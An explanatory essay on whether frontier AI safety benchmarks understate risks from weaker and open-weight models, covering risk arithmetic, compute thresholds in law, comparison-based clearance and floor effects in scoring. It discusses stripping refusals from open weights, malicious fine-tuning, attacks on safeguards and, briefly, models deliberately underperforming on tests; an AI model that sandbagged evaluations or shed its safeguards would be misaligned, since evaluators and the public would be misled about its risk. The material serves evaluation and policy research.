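# Do frontier AI benchmarks miss the risks of low-end and open-weight models?

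## Frontier tests, low-end models and open weights

Frontier AI benchmarks test what the most capable AI models can do. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run some of them before releasing a new model to find out whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Developers and policymakers often use the same tests to judge smaller, cheaper or openly downloadable models, whose scores are harder to interpret. A model that fails a virology test cannot do much virology, but it may still do harmful things the test doesn't measure, such as writing millions of scam messages or giving all the information it has to a user who has removed its refusals.

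### What the tests measure

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised, often quantitative test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. The result is usually a percentage. A dangerous-capability evaluation is narrower and is meant to measure how far a model's skill brings a particular person or group towards a particular harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this using a ladder and a gate. The ladder is what the actor already has, such as money, training, materials and access. The model adds rungs, and the gate is the point at which the harm becomes feasible. An explanation of uranium enrichment barely helps a novice build a bomb, because the novice has no centrifuges, but it may help a state that already runs a nuclear programme.

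*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, describes three main ways evaluators measure this: automated assessments; red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw harmful help out of the model; and uplift trials, which compare people who have the model with people who do not. The choice of method can change the result. CSIS reports one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 participants did the work in a real laboratory, and the models, which dated from mid-2025, had no significant effect on whether participants completed its several stages. Writing a protocol is much easier to test than growing a virus, but it is also much further from the harm.

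The tests concentrate on a few domains. Most large developers now publish a frontier safety policy, which commits them to specific safeguards if a model's measured capability crosses a threshold. Zhang, citing a tracker kept by the evaluation non-profit METR, notes that nearly all of these policies set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for offensive cyber operations. A third common concern is the automation of AI research, since a model that could do its developers' work might speed up progress faster than anyone could check it. The fourth is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes test material that includes laboratory troubleshooting questions, cyber tasks graded from novice to expert,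 and software jobs that would take a person an hour.

Frontier tests focus on the four domains because the potential harms are severe. OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), reserves its "High" level for capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers and government institutes now regard a major AI-assisted terrorist attack using cyber, biological or chemical means as a credible possibility. Bengio and colleagues also document AI-enabled fraud, blackmail and fake intimate imagery, which don't clearly fit any of the four domains.

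### Small, cheap and open

A model's size, its price and whether its weights are open can each vary without the others. Size is the number of parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts. Price is what a user pays, usually per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Writers on AI policy often treat small, cheap and open models as the same group, which is understandable. DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, was open and inexpensive to run, and open models still tend to cost less than closed ones, as CBS News notes in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

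Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a very large open model. Its documentation page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active for any one token. At release it ranked fourth worldwide on a widely used composite index, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. It cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) contrasts this pricing with R1's, noting that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute for closed models.

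Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in September 2026, is the reverse case. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) describes a model for "cost-effective scaling" that users can reach only through Google's own apps and programming interface. The developer site Tenten gives its introductory price as $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output, a quarter of Kimi K3's rates, but warns that the model may use more tokens on hard tasks, so a low price per token may not mean a low price per job. Flash is clearly not a low-end model in coding. Tenten reports that it scored 73.7% on DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, and Moonshot's table gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 73.0%, though the set-ups may differ and the gap is too small to rank the two models.

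A model's size is only a rough guide to its capability. *JFinBench* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese financial certification exams, found a correlation of 0.82 between score and parameter count across nine open-weight models. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beat three different trillion-parameter models with about half as many parameters. *Think Fast* (2026) estimated how long a task models can complete without writing out their reasoning. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, managed tasks of about a minute, level with models more than 30 times its size. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, with 109 billion parameters, managed only six seconds, about the same as models with one to three billion. Some of the poor results may reflect the test set-up, since the researchers did not tailor their methods to any of the open models.

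"Low-end model" therefore has to mean a model well below the frontier in capability, whatever its size, price or manner of release. Most are small and cheap. Llama 3.2 1B, with a billion parameters and a limit of about three seconds in *Think Fast*, is a clear example. Open-weight models can fall anywhere in the capability range, which is why *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risky requests, puts the open-weight GLM-5.1 in its frontier group. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found that the largest of the ten most downloaded open text models was about 400 times the size of the smallest. They doubted that one label could cover such different risks.

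The three properties also affect risk in different ways. Size limits who can run a model on their own machines. Moonshot ships Kimi K3 at four-bit precision, and even then the weights alone need roughly 1.4 terabytes of memory. A 31-billion-parameter model at the same precision needs about 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good consumer graphics card. Price limits how often people can afford to use a model. Open weights take away the developer's control, because anyone with a copy can remove the model's refusals and no one can recall the copy.

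### Risk as a product

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. For misuse it helps to split the probability up:

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times c \times f \times S$$

- $N$ is the number of attempts to use the model for a given harm.
- $c$ is the chance that the model can supply the step the person needs and lacks.
- $f$ is the chance that the safeguards fail. These include refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans.
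- $S$ is the severity of the harm when an attempt succeeds.

A model's risk profile is a set of such products, one for each kind of harm. For accidents, $N$ is the number of uses in which an error could hurt someone, and $c$ is the chance that the model makes the error, which may well fall as models improve.

A capability score is only a rough measure of $c$, because test questions stand in for the step a person is missing, and different people are missing different steps. Other tools measure $f$. For example, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, estimates how often an attack on a model's safeguards succeeds in getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Testing a model alone cannot determine $N$ or $S$, because both depend on who wants to do harm and how well society defends itself. For this reason, *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from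 the open-model developer Thinking Machines, treats the state of the surrounding defences as a separate question from the safety of the model.

Some invented numbers show how much the neglected factors can matter. Suppose a thousand people try the same misuse with each of two models. The first is a closed frontier model that can supply the step half the time and whose safeguards fail 2% of the time, which gives 10 successes. The second is a weak open model that can supply the step only 5% of the time, but its users have removed every safeguard, which gives 50. If the harm instead needs expert virology and the weak model's $c$ drops to 1 in 100,000, its expected number of successes falls to 0.01, and the missing safeguards hardly matter. For a phishing email, $c$ is probably close to 1 for both models, so both would get about the same capability score.

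The product measures total harm, but policy arguments usually concern marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what is already available. To estimate that, one has to subtract the harm the same people could have done with a search engine or an older model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that an open model adds very little risk if it merely repeats capabilities already cheaply available elsewhere.

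The factors are not independent. A low price raises $N$ and can also raise $c$. CyberScoop, a security news outlet, quotes a tester who finds that cheap models can outperform the big ones on hacking tasks if he gives them more time. Open weights affect three factors at once: more kinds of people gain access, users can remove the safeguards, and a skilled team can train the model further. Tse and colleagues therefore want evaluators to measure the capabilities such a team could get from the weights, rather than those of the model as released. They conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

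Safety policies create another link, between $c$ and $f$. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because the models scored too high on capability tests to rule out that they would help novices make biological weapons. A model that scores low does not trigger these safeguards, so any risk it poses by other routes remains unchanged.

### The argument and the case against it

The case that frontier tests leave something out has four steps:

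1. Frontier benchmarks measure the capability for severe harm, at the top of the range.
2. Some risks do not rise and fall with that capability.
3. Low-end or open-weight models carry such risks.
4. So a low score on a frontier benchmark does not show that a model's risk is low.

A low score on frontier tests is poor evidence that a model is safe, but this does not imply that weak models are dangerous, or more dangerous than strong ones. Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3.8 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities in the company's frontier-risk domains compared with the previous model, but in the same document its automated measure of unsafe answers across languages rose by 5.4 percentage points. Google's reviewers attributed nearly all the flagged losses to false alarms or minor lapses, so the example shows only that the two measures can give different results.

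Some worries about small models don't support the argument. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) objects that governments sort AI systems by the computing power needed to build or run them, while abilities that once required a frontier system have spread to models that run on modest hardware. This is a good objection to rules based on computing power, but a capability test would catch the small models he has in mind if someone ran it on them.

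The opposing view uses the same product but emphasizes that if $c$ is close to zero, so is expected harm, however many people try and however few safeguards remain. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reported in early 2025 that companies had long justified releases by arguing that a model that cannot do dangerous things must be safe to release. This argument is hard to fault for the worst harms, because even ten thousand attempts with a model that cannot troubleshoot a cell culture will not produce a virus. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models, so removing them from a small model adds comparatively little. They recommend only lighter measures, such as simplified evaluation, for open releases well below the frontier.

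Defenders of frontier testing can add that it gives early warning about weaker models, because a frontier model can probably already do what a laptop model will do next year, and evaluators are there to record it. Bengio and colleagues put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and a Mozilla estimate in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* puts the gap at just over four months. On this view, a second set of tests for weaker models would mostly repeat known results. Defenders can also argue that frontier tests were never meant to cover fraud and harassment, so omitting them is not a failure of the tests.

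The companies in this dispute have commercial interests in it. Tom's Hardware points out that the big American laboratories are warning of AI risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models weaken their commercial advantage. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The signatories argued that defenders need capable models too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered days later that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

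The two positions are closer than they look on engineered pandemics, where hardly anyone thinks that a truly weak model adds much risk. They disagree about how quickly $c$ falls below the frontier for other harms, whether many small harms can add up to something comparable to a few catastrophic ones, and how much the early warning is worth. Bengio and colleagues caution that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound even when each looks acceptable. A warning of four or twelve months helps only to the extent that governments and defenders act on it before the weights are public.

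## Which smaller and open models are tested, and for what

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require dangerous-capability tests for only some models, selected mostly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Companies then decide which of their own models get the full set of tests, and a cheaper model may get little more than a comparison with one already on the market.

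### Thresholds in law

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of the most advanced models have had to evaluate them for such risks since August 2025, according to *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Lahav and colleagues, 2026). Tse and colleagues note that even providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections.

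Below the threshold, developers of some open models are exempt from maintaining technical documentation. According to the European Open Source AI Index, the exemption covers models with a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European threshold. That total includes the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million face the heaviest duties, which include publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same compute threshold.

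A common rule of thumb translates these thresholds into model sizes:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times T$$

Here $C$ is training compute, $P$ is the number of parameters active for each token, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the training text. Training a model with 31 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a little over a quarter of the European threshold. A model with one billion parameters trained on the same text would need less than a hundredth of the threshold.

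By the same formula, even a very strong open model could fall outside the American laws. Kimi K3 has about 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the amount that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) gives for Alibaba's Qwen3-max, the total would be about $2.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. That is about twice the European threshold but less than a quarter of California's. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and other later training, which can add substantially to the total, and Moonshot's real figure may be quite different.

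The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act lets a developer skip the independent outside evaluation it otherwise calls for if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks are already acceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks. The developer must also foresee no new route to systemic harm, and know of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would raise the risk. The condition about safeguards should stop a developer from using a well-protected closed model as the reference for an open one.

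### When companies test

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frontier safety frameworks that twelve companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. They observe that new laws increasingly include these frameworks in their reporting requirements. A company's own rules about which models to test can therefore gain some legal weight.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several of the largest AI developers, describes the industry's general practice in its technical report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Because a thorough assessment needs experts and takes time, many developers decide in advance how much performance must improve, or how much time must pass, before they do one.

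Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have a trigger of this kind. It called for a comprehensive assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last model assessed, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had built up. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that version with one organised around published risk reports. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every new frontier model OpenAI plans to release, as well as significant changes to how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights. A distilled model, which is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one, is covered if its capabilities are unexpectedly high.

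Most of these triggers respond to gains in capability. A cheaper, weaker version of a model that a company has already tested usually doesn't set them off, even if it is more willing to help with harmful requests or will have ten times as many users.

The Frontier Model Forum makes an exception for models that score below the frontier on general benchmarks but have a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer or interpreting laboratory images. It recommends that specialists decide whether the new ability changes the risk. Tse and colleagues go further for open models. They want developers to repeat the affected tests whenever the training data, post-training methods, architecture, tools or mode of release change materially. Under that rule, a decision to publish an existing model's weights would require new testing, even though the model is no more capable than before.

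### What developers report about cheaper models

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card or model card released with the model. The cards for cheaper models tend to rely on comparisons. For example, Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3.8 Flash relative to the previous model.

A capability result led directly to weaker protection for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic concluded that the model posed only limited risks of helping to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so it released Haiku under a less restrictive safety standard than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. That decision is reasonable for weapons risks, since the stricter standard exists mainly because of them.

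OpenAI did considerably more for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to the models' card, one of two questions OpenAI added to its usual tests was whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, up to the company's "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cyber operations. OpenAI's staff played the attacker, using the company's own training tools, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area. The smaller gpt-oss-20b presumably wouldn't either.

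OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and decided that it would not. On most of the evaluations, at least one existing open model, without any special training, came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. This is a fairly good estimate of marginal risk because it compares open models with open models. But it does not show that the existing models were safe. If they already gave attackers significant help, a new model of the same strength would pass the same test.

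Model cards can also omit details outsiders need to check them. Some developers try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, found the results hard to compare because model cards often omit how much data was removed or how much compute the filtering took. A reader who sees a low biology score on such a card can't easily tell whether the developer removed the knowledge well, removed it badly, or never needed to remove it.

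### Clearing a model by comparison

Many of these decisions are based on what the Frontier Model Forum calls a relative capability assessment. The evaluator picks benchmarks related to the risk, runs them on the new model and a reference model under the same conditions, and compares the scores. For biology, the benchmarks might include LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks, and WMDP, which covers knowledge that could be useful for making weapons. General exams such as MMLU and GPQA check broader ability. Evaluators can start with a subset of the questions and run the rest only if the model comes close to a level of concern.

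According to the Frontier Model Forum, such a comparison is usually enough to assess models below the frontier. If it isn't, evaluators move on to a bottleneck assessment, which tests whether the model can help people past a particular step that would otherwise stop them from causing severe harm. If the model passes every such test, they may simulate a large part of an attack from start to finish. Weaker models often don't reach these more expensive stages.

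The method grew out of the older argument that a model unable to do harm must be safe to release. Transformer described this argument as starting to fail for the best models. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on a test of correcting errors in laboratory protocols only about two months after the test came out, close to the 79% scored by human experts with internet access. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, predicted that arguments from inability would fail within a year. They became much harder to make for frontier models, but they can still be made for a weaker model by comparing it with a stronger one.

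The comparison supports releasing a new model if it is less capable than one that evaluators judged safe without any safeguards. It also supports release if the new model is about as capable as one that is safe because of its safeguards, provided that the developer will protect the new model in a similar way. Shortening the rule to "this model scores below one that is already on the market" leaves out the conditions about safeguards.

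The invented figures below show what happens then. They use the product from the previous section and assume 1,000 attempts at a harmful task in each case.

| Model | Chance that it can help | Chance that safeguards fail | Attempts assisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed reference model | 60% | 2% | 12 |
| Weaker closed model with the same safeguards | 20% | 2% | 4 |
| Weaker open model with no safeguards | 20% | 100% | 200 |
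| Weaker open model, for a harm that needs a step it cannot supply | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The comparison gives the right answer for the weaker closed model. Its safeguards fail as often as the reference model's, but it is less capable, so it assists 4 attempts while the reference model assists 12. The weaker open model would score as well on the benchmarks as the weaker closed model, but it assists 200 attempts.

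To assist no more attempts than the reference model, the open model would need a chance of helping below $0.60 \times 0.02 = 1.2\%$, which would make it 50 times less able to help than the closed model. Being three times less able is far too small a gap. If the reference model's safeguards failed 20% of the time instead of 2%, the open model would only need to be five times less able. Better safeguards on closed models therefore make them less suitable as a standard for clearing open ones.

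This is a fault in the shortened rule. Under the Frontier Model Forum's conditions, the closed model could not serve as the reference for an open release, because without its safeguards it would assist 600 attempts, and nobody had judged that acceptable. A suitable reference would be an older model that evaluators had considered safe without safeguards. They would still need to measure what the open model can do after someone has modified it. The figures above also assume that both models attract the same number of attempts.

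The last row of the table is the best case for relying on capability, and bottleneck assessments are meant to show that a model belongs in that row. An evaluator might test whether a novice using the model can do laboratory work that novices normally get wrong, and treat performance well below an expert's as evidence that the bottleneck remains.

In practice, the zero is less certain than it is in the table. The Frontier Model Forum warns that experts can pick the wrong bottleneck. A model that is useless for thinking up new biological threats might still help an attacker in another way that nobody tested. An attacker could also combine two models, using one for ideas and another for the practical details. And a model that fails now may succeed later with better tools. Developers may therefore treat an assessment as valid only for a limited time, but if the weights are already public, a later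 assessment comes too late to withhold them.

The difference in safeguards between real models can be about as large as in the invented comparison. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. SaferAI put it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks, whereas Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. This is evidence about open weights and refusals, but GLM-5.2 is much too capable to show how a low-end model would behave.

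The unfinished benchmark also shows why scores can be hard to compare. A model that declines to answer gets a low score for reasons unrelated to its ability. If an evaluator counts refusals as failures, a cautious model will look incapable, and an equally capable but more compliant model will look more dangerous than it is by comparison. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a low score comes from refusals or deliberate underperformance. For testing, some developers keep versions of their models that refuse less often, but outside evaluators of a closed model may not be able to get them.

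Some evidence supports the assumption that general ability predicts dangerous ability. Liu and colleagues, at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had AI agents attempt capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The agents did well on easy and moderately difficult tasks but consistently failed those that needed long-term planning or complex reverse engineering. Success correlated strongly with general reasoning ability, so a lower general score is probably a useful sign of lower hacking ability on average. An individual model can be an exception, for example if someone has trained it specifically for hacking.

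### Who tests open-weight models

The most direct evidence about open releases comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It applied its own four criteria for "proportional evaluation", meaning evaluation suited to the particular risks of open weights. One family met all four, and most met none.

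A family could miss all four criteria and still have gone through conventional capability tests, so this result is not a count of untested models. Paskov and colleagues drew up the criteria because they think existing practices, which developers mostly designed for closed models, fail to account for the risks of open ones. The review also weights families equally, so one that almost nobody uses counts as much as one with millions of downloads. The researchers who proposed the criteria also did the scoring, so a developer might reasonably dispute the criteria.

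*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes tests of open models under malicious fine-tuning as uncommon. Tse and colleagues find that most current evaluations do not systematically compare an open model with the tools and closed models that people could already use. Without that comparison, even a careful capability test cannot show how much risk the open model adds.

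Outsiders do some of the testing that developers don't do, which is easier with open models because anyone can download them. Liu and colleagues ran frontier-risk tests on 13 models, seven of them open, to study how risk varies with scale and openness. The open models ranged from Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, to Moonshot's Kimi K2, with a trillion. This range covers a good part of the market, but even the smallest model is far larger than the models that run on an ordinary phone. Their February 2026 update covered cyber offence, persuasion, deception, AI research and self-replication, but did not update their earlier work on biological and chemical risks.

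Governments have been less consistent. The UK AI Security Institute tests open-weight models on short cyber tasks and on ranges, simulated networks that an agent must work through. In the United States, the Trump administration's voluntary safety review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in Tech Policy Press. This would leave out capable Chinese models that American companies already use, as well as American ones from Meta and the start-up Reflection AI. MacCarthy opposes the exclusion, which he attributes partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. He also says that little is known about the programme, so the details may turn out to be different.

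The models that get less testing make up a sizable part of the market. Liu and colleagues cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, in which open models accounted for about a third of all tokens by late 2025. OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical of AI users, and the figure leaves out everyone who runs a model on their own hardware.

Some open-model developers test their models before publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that SaferAI tested. Citing dual-use risks, Z.AI first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through its API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework that presents this release as a good example, so the account isn't independent.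 Still, with a staged release, a developer can find problems before the weights are public.

### The case for lighter testing

Testing every small model as thoroughly as a frontier model would be a poor use of money and expertise. The laboratory trial that CSIS describes needed real equipment and 153 volunteers. Repeating it for a model that cannot answer basic virology questions would almost certainly produce the expected result, and would take specialists' time away from models whose results are in doubt.

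Proportionality is a general principle of EU law. The Joint Research Centre (2026), the European Commission's research service, explains how Mougan and colleagues apply it to AI testing in three steps. Suitability means that a test gives enough information about a specific risk. Necessity, in EU law, normally means that no less burdensome measure would work equally well. Balancing means weighing the test's burden against its benefit. A large laboratory trial of a weak model would probably fail on necessity, because a cheap set of questions can show that the model lacks the knowledge.

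The number of models is another obstacle. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and that is only one kind of modification. Open models often pass through several developers, sometimes in different countries, before they reach a user. Full testing at each stage would be impossible, and it isn't obvious who should do it. Tse and colleagues write that under the EU's code of practice, someone who modifies a model becomes its provider once the changes significantly affect its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A hobbyist who adapts a small model to a new language would normally fall far short of that threshold.

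Small developers would also feel the burden most. A company with billions in revenue can employ a biosecurity team, but a university group that publishes a three-billion-parameter model usually can't. If the group had to pay for expert red-teaming, it might not publish the model, and researchers couldn't study or adapt it. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open models near the frontier to avoid burdening the wider open ecosystem in this way. They reserve the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and recommend standardised tests for open models that match them.

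These are good arguments against giving every model the full set of frontier tests, but weaker arguments for letting capability alone decide how much testing a model gets. Checking how often a small model agrees to write a scam message costs very little and, under the proportionality principle, could easily be worth more than another biology exam. The large number of modified models is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because a few base models underlie a large share of the applications built on open weights. Tse and colleagues point out that flaws in a base model spread to everything built on it, and that later fixes reach only the developers who install them. Testing a popular base model once, before release, would therefore cover much of what people later build, and the companies behind the most popular ones, such as Alibaba and Google, can afford it.

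## What a hard benchmark shows about a weaker model

A weak model that fails a very hard test probably can't do what the test requires. But the failure doesn't help much in comparing it with other weak models, because nearly all of them fail too. Developers and policymakers who rely on low scores need to know whether they are trying to find out if a model can do the task or how it compares with other weak models.

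### Why hard questions don't separate weak models

Item response theory is a branch of statistics that testing specialists developed for human exams. It relates a person's chance of answering a question correctly to the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Researchers now apply it to AI models by treating each model as a test-taker. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) traces the simplest version to Rasch in 1960, and a version with two numbers for each question to Lord in 1980. In the two-number version, the chance of a correct answer is

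$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

- $\theta$ is the model's ability.
- $b$ is the question's difficulty, on the same scale as ability.
- $a$ is the question's discrimination, meaning how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty.

A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The amount a question reveals about a model's ability, known as its information, is

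$$I = a^2 P(1 - P)$$

The information from a question is highest when $P$ is one half and falls towards zero when the model is almost certain to pass or fail. Suppose a question has $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. For a model with an ability of 3, $P$ is 0.5 and the information is $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.0$. For a model with an ability of 0, $P$ is about 0.0025 and the information is only about 0.01. It would take about a hundred such questions to learn as much about the weak model as we can learn about the strong model from a single question.

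The table compares a test of 100 questions at this difficulty with an easier test whose questions all have $b = 0$ and the same discrimination.

| Model's ability | Information per hard question | Expected score on hard test | Expected score on easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 50 | 99.8 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 1.8 | 88 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 50 |
| −1 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 12 |

The two weakest models would most likely both score zero on the hard test, even though one would get about 50 questions right on the easier test and the other about 12. Statisticians call this loss of information about low scorers a floor effect. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the floor is about 25%, and luck could easily move a guessing model's score on 100 questions by four points in either direction.

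One remedy is adaptive testing, which chooses different questions for different models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a procedure in which the tester picks the most informative question for the model's estimated ability, updates the estimate based on the answer, and repeats. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) found, in a simulation with the commonsense reasoning benchmark HellaSwag, that the most informative questions changed drastically as a model's ability rose.

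Adaptive testing doesn't help with a weaker model if every question in the bank is at frontier level, because the tester has nothing easier to switch to. When every model fails a question, the data can't show how hard it is. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* notes that the estimated difficulty then tends towards infinity.

Tests of safe behaviour have the same problem. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applied the two-number model to safety benchmarks, where "ability" means how reliably a model answers safely. The most informative prompts for the median model had a difficulty close to its ability. Prompts that separate well-protected models may therefore reveal little about models that comply with almost every request.

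The theory also assumes that one ability explains a model's answers to every question. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions* relaxes this assumption by giving each model and each question a position on a shared map. If two models have the same overall ability, the one closer to a question is more likely to answer it correctly. A weak model can therefore do unexpectedly well on some questions, such as those on a subject that featured heavily in its training.

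### Ranking and ruling out

A score of zero can still be strong evidence that a model lacks a particular ability. In the example above, a model with an ability of 3 would get all 100 hard questions wrong less than once in $10^{30}$ tests. A zero therefore rules out an ability of 3, even though the evaluator can't use it to tell an ability of 0 from one of −1. If the harm requires an ability of 3, the evaluator doesn't need to know how far below 3 the model is.

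A score of zero is less reassuring when a benchmark has few tasks. A model that fails 100 comparable tasks could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 1,000 attempts at misuse would produce about 30 successes. Someone who can tell when an answer works can also keep trying, and 50 independent attempts would give them a 78% chance of at least one success. Retrying helps less with a biological virus, where each attempt takes weeks in a laboratory, than with software, where a program can check thousands of answers.

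Even a long test rules out a harm only under certain conditions:

1. The harm requires the tested step, and the people attempting it can't manage that step in another way.
2. The test is no harder than the step is in practice.
3. The evaluators brought out as much of the model's ability as an attacker could.
4. The model tried to succeed.

The first condition can fail because evaluators chose the wrong step, a concern the Frontier Model Forum raises about bottleneck assessments. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) add that evaluators will probably overlook some routes to harm altogether.

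The second can fail when a test requires a model to work alone. A model that cannot break into a simulated network by itself might still explain an error message to a person who is doing most of the work. The test is then harder than the task the attacker needs help with, so failing it is weak evidence that the model cannot help.

Barnett and Thiergart's paper is mainly about the third condition. They argue that tests can show the minimum a model can do but not the maximum, because better prompting, tools or training may reveal more. Their main example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark in which models exploit software vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited 5% of one common type. When another team gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several.

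For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart set evaluators the more achievable goal of getting more out of the model than attackers can. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, but they may not match a government with specialists and a large budget. A company testing a closed model also has advantages that outsiders lack, such as the ability to fine-tune it. Publishing the weights removes most of those advantages, so when a model fails a test of dangerous capabilities, that is weaker evidence of safety if the model is open than if it is closed.

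The argument is less convincing for very weak models. Taken literally, it would mean that no failed test could clear any model, even GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-4 Turbo was one of the strongest models of its time, and it already succeeded occasionally before it had the better scaffold. A model with a billion parameters that also fails much easier tasks in the same field is much further from succeeding. Evaluators can strengthen a claim that a model can't do a task by including those easier tasks, which would show how close the model is to the dangerous step.

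### The same preparation for every model

Models also differ in how well their training prepared them for a particular test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured this by giving every model the same preparation. They first tested 61 models, none with more than 14 billion parameters, as released on 24 benchmarks in subjects such as language, mathematics and medicine. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions and tested the resulting 1,464 models.

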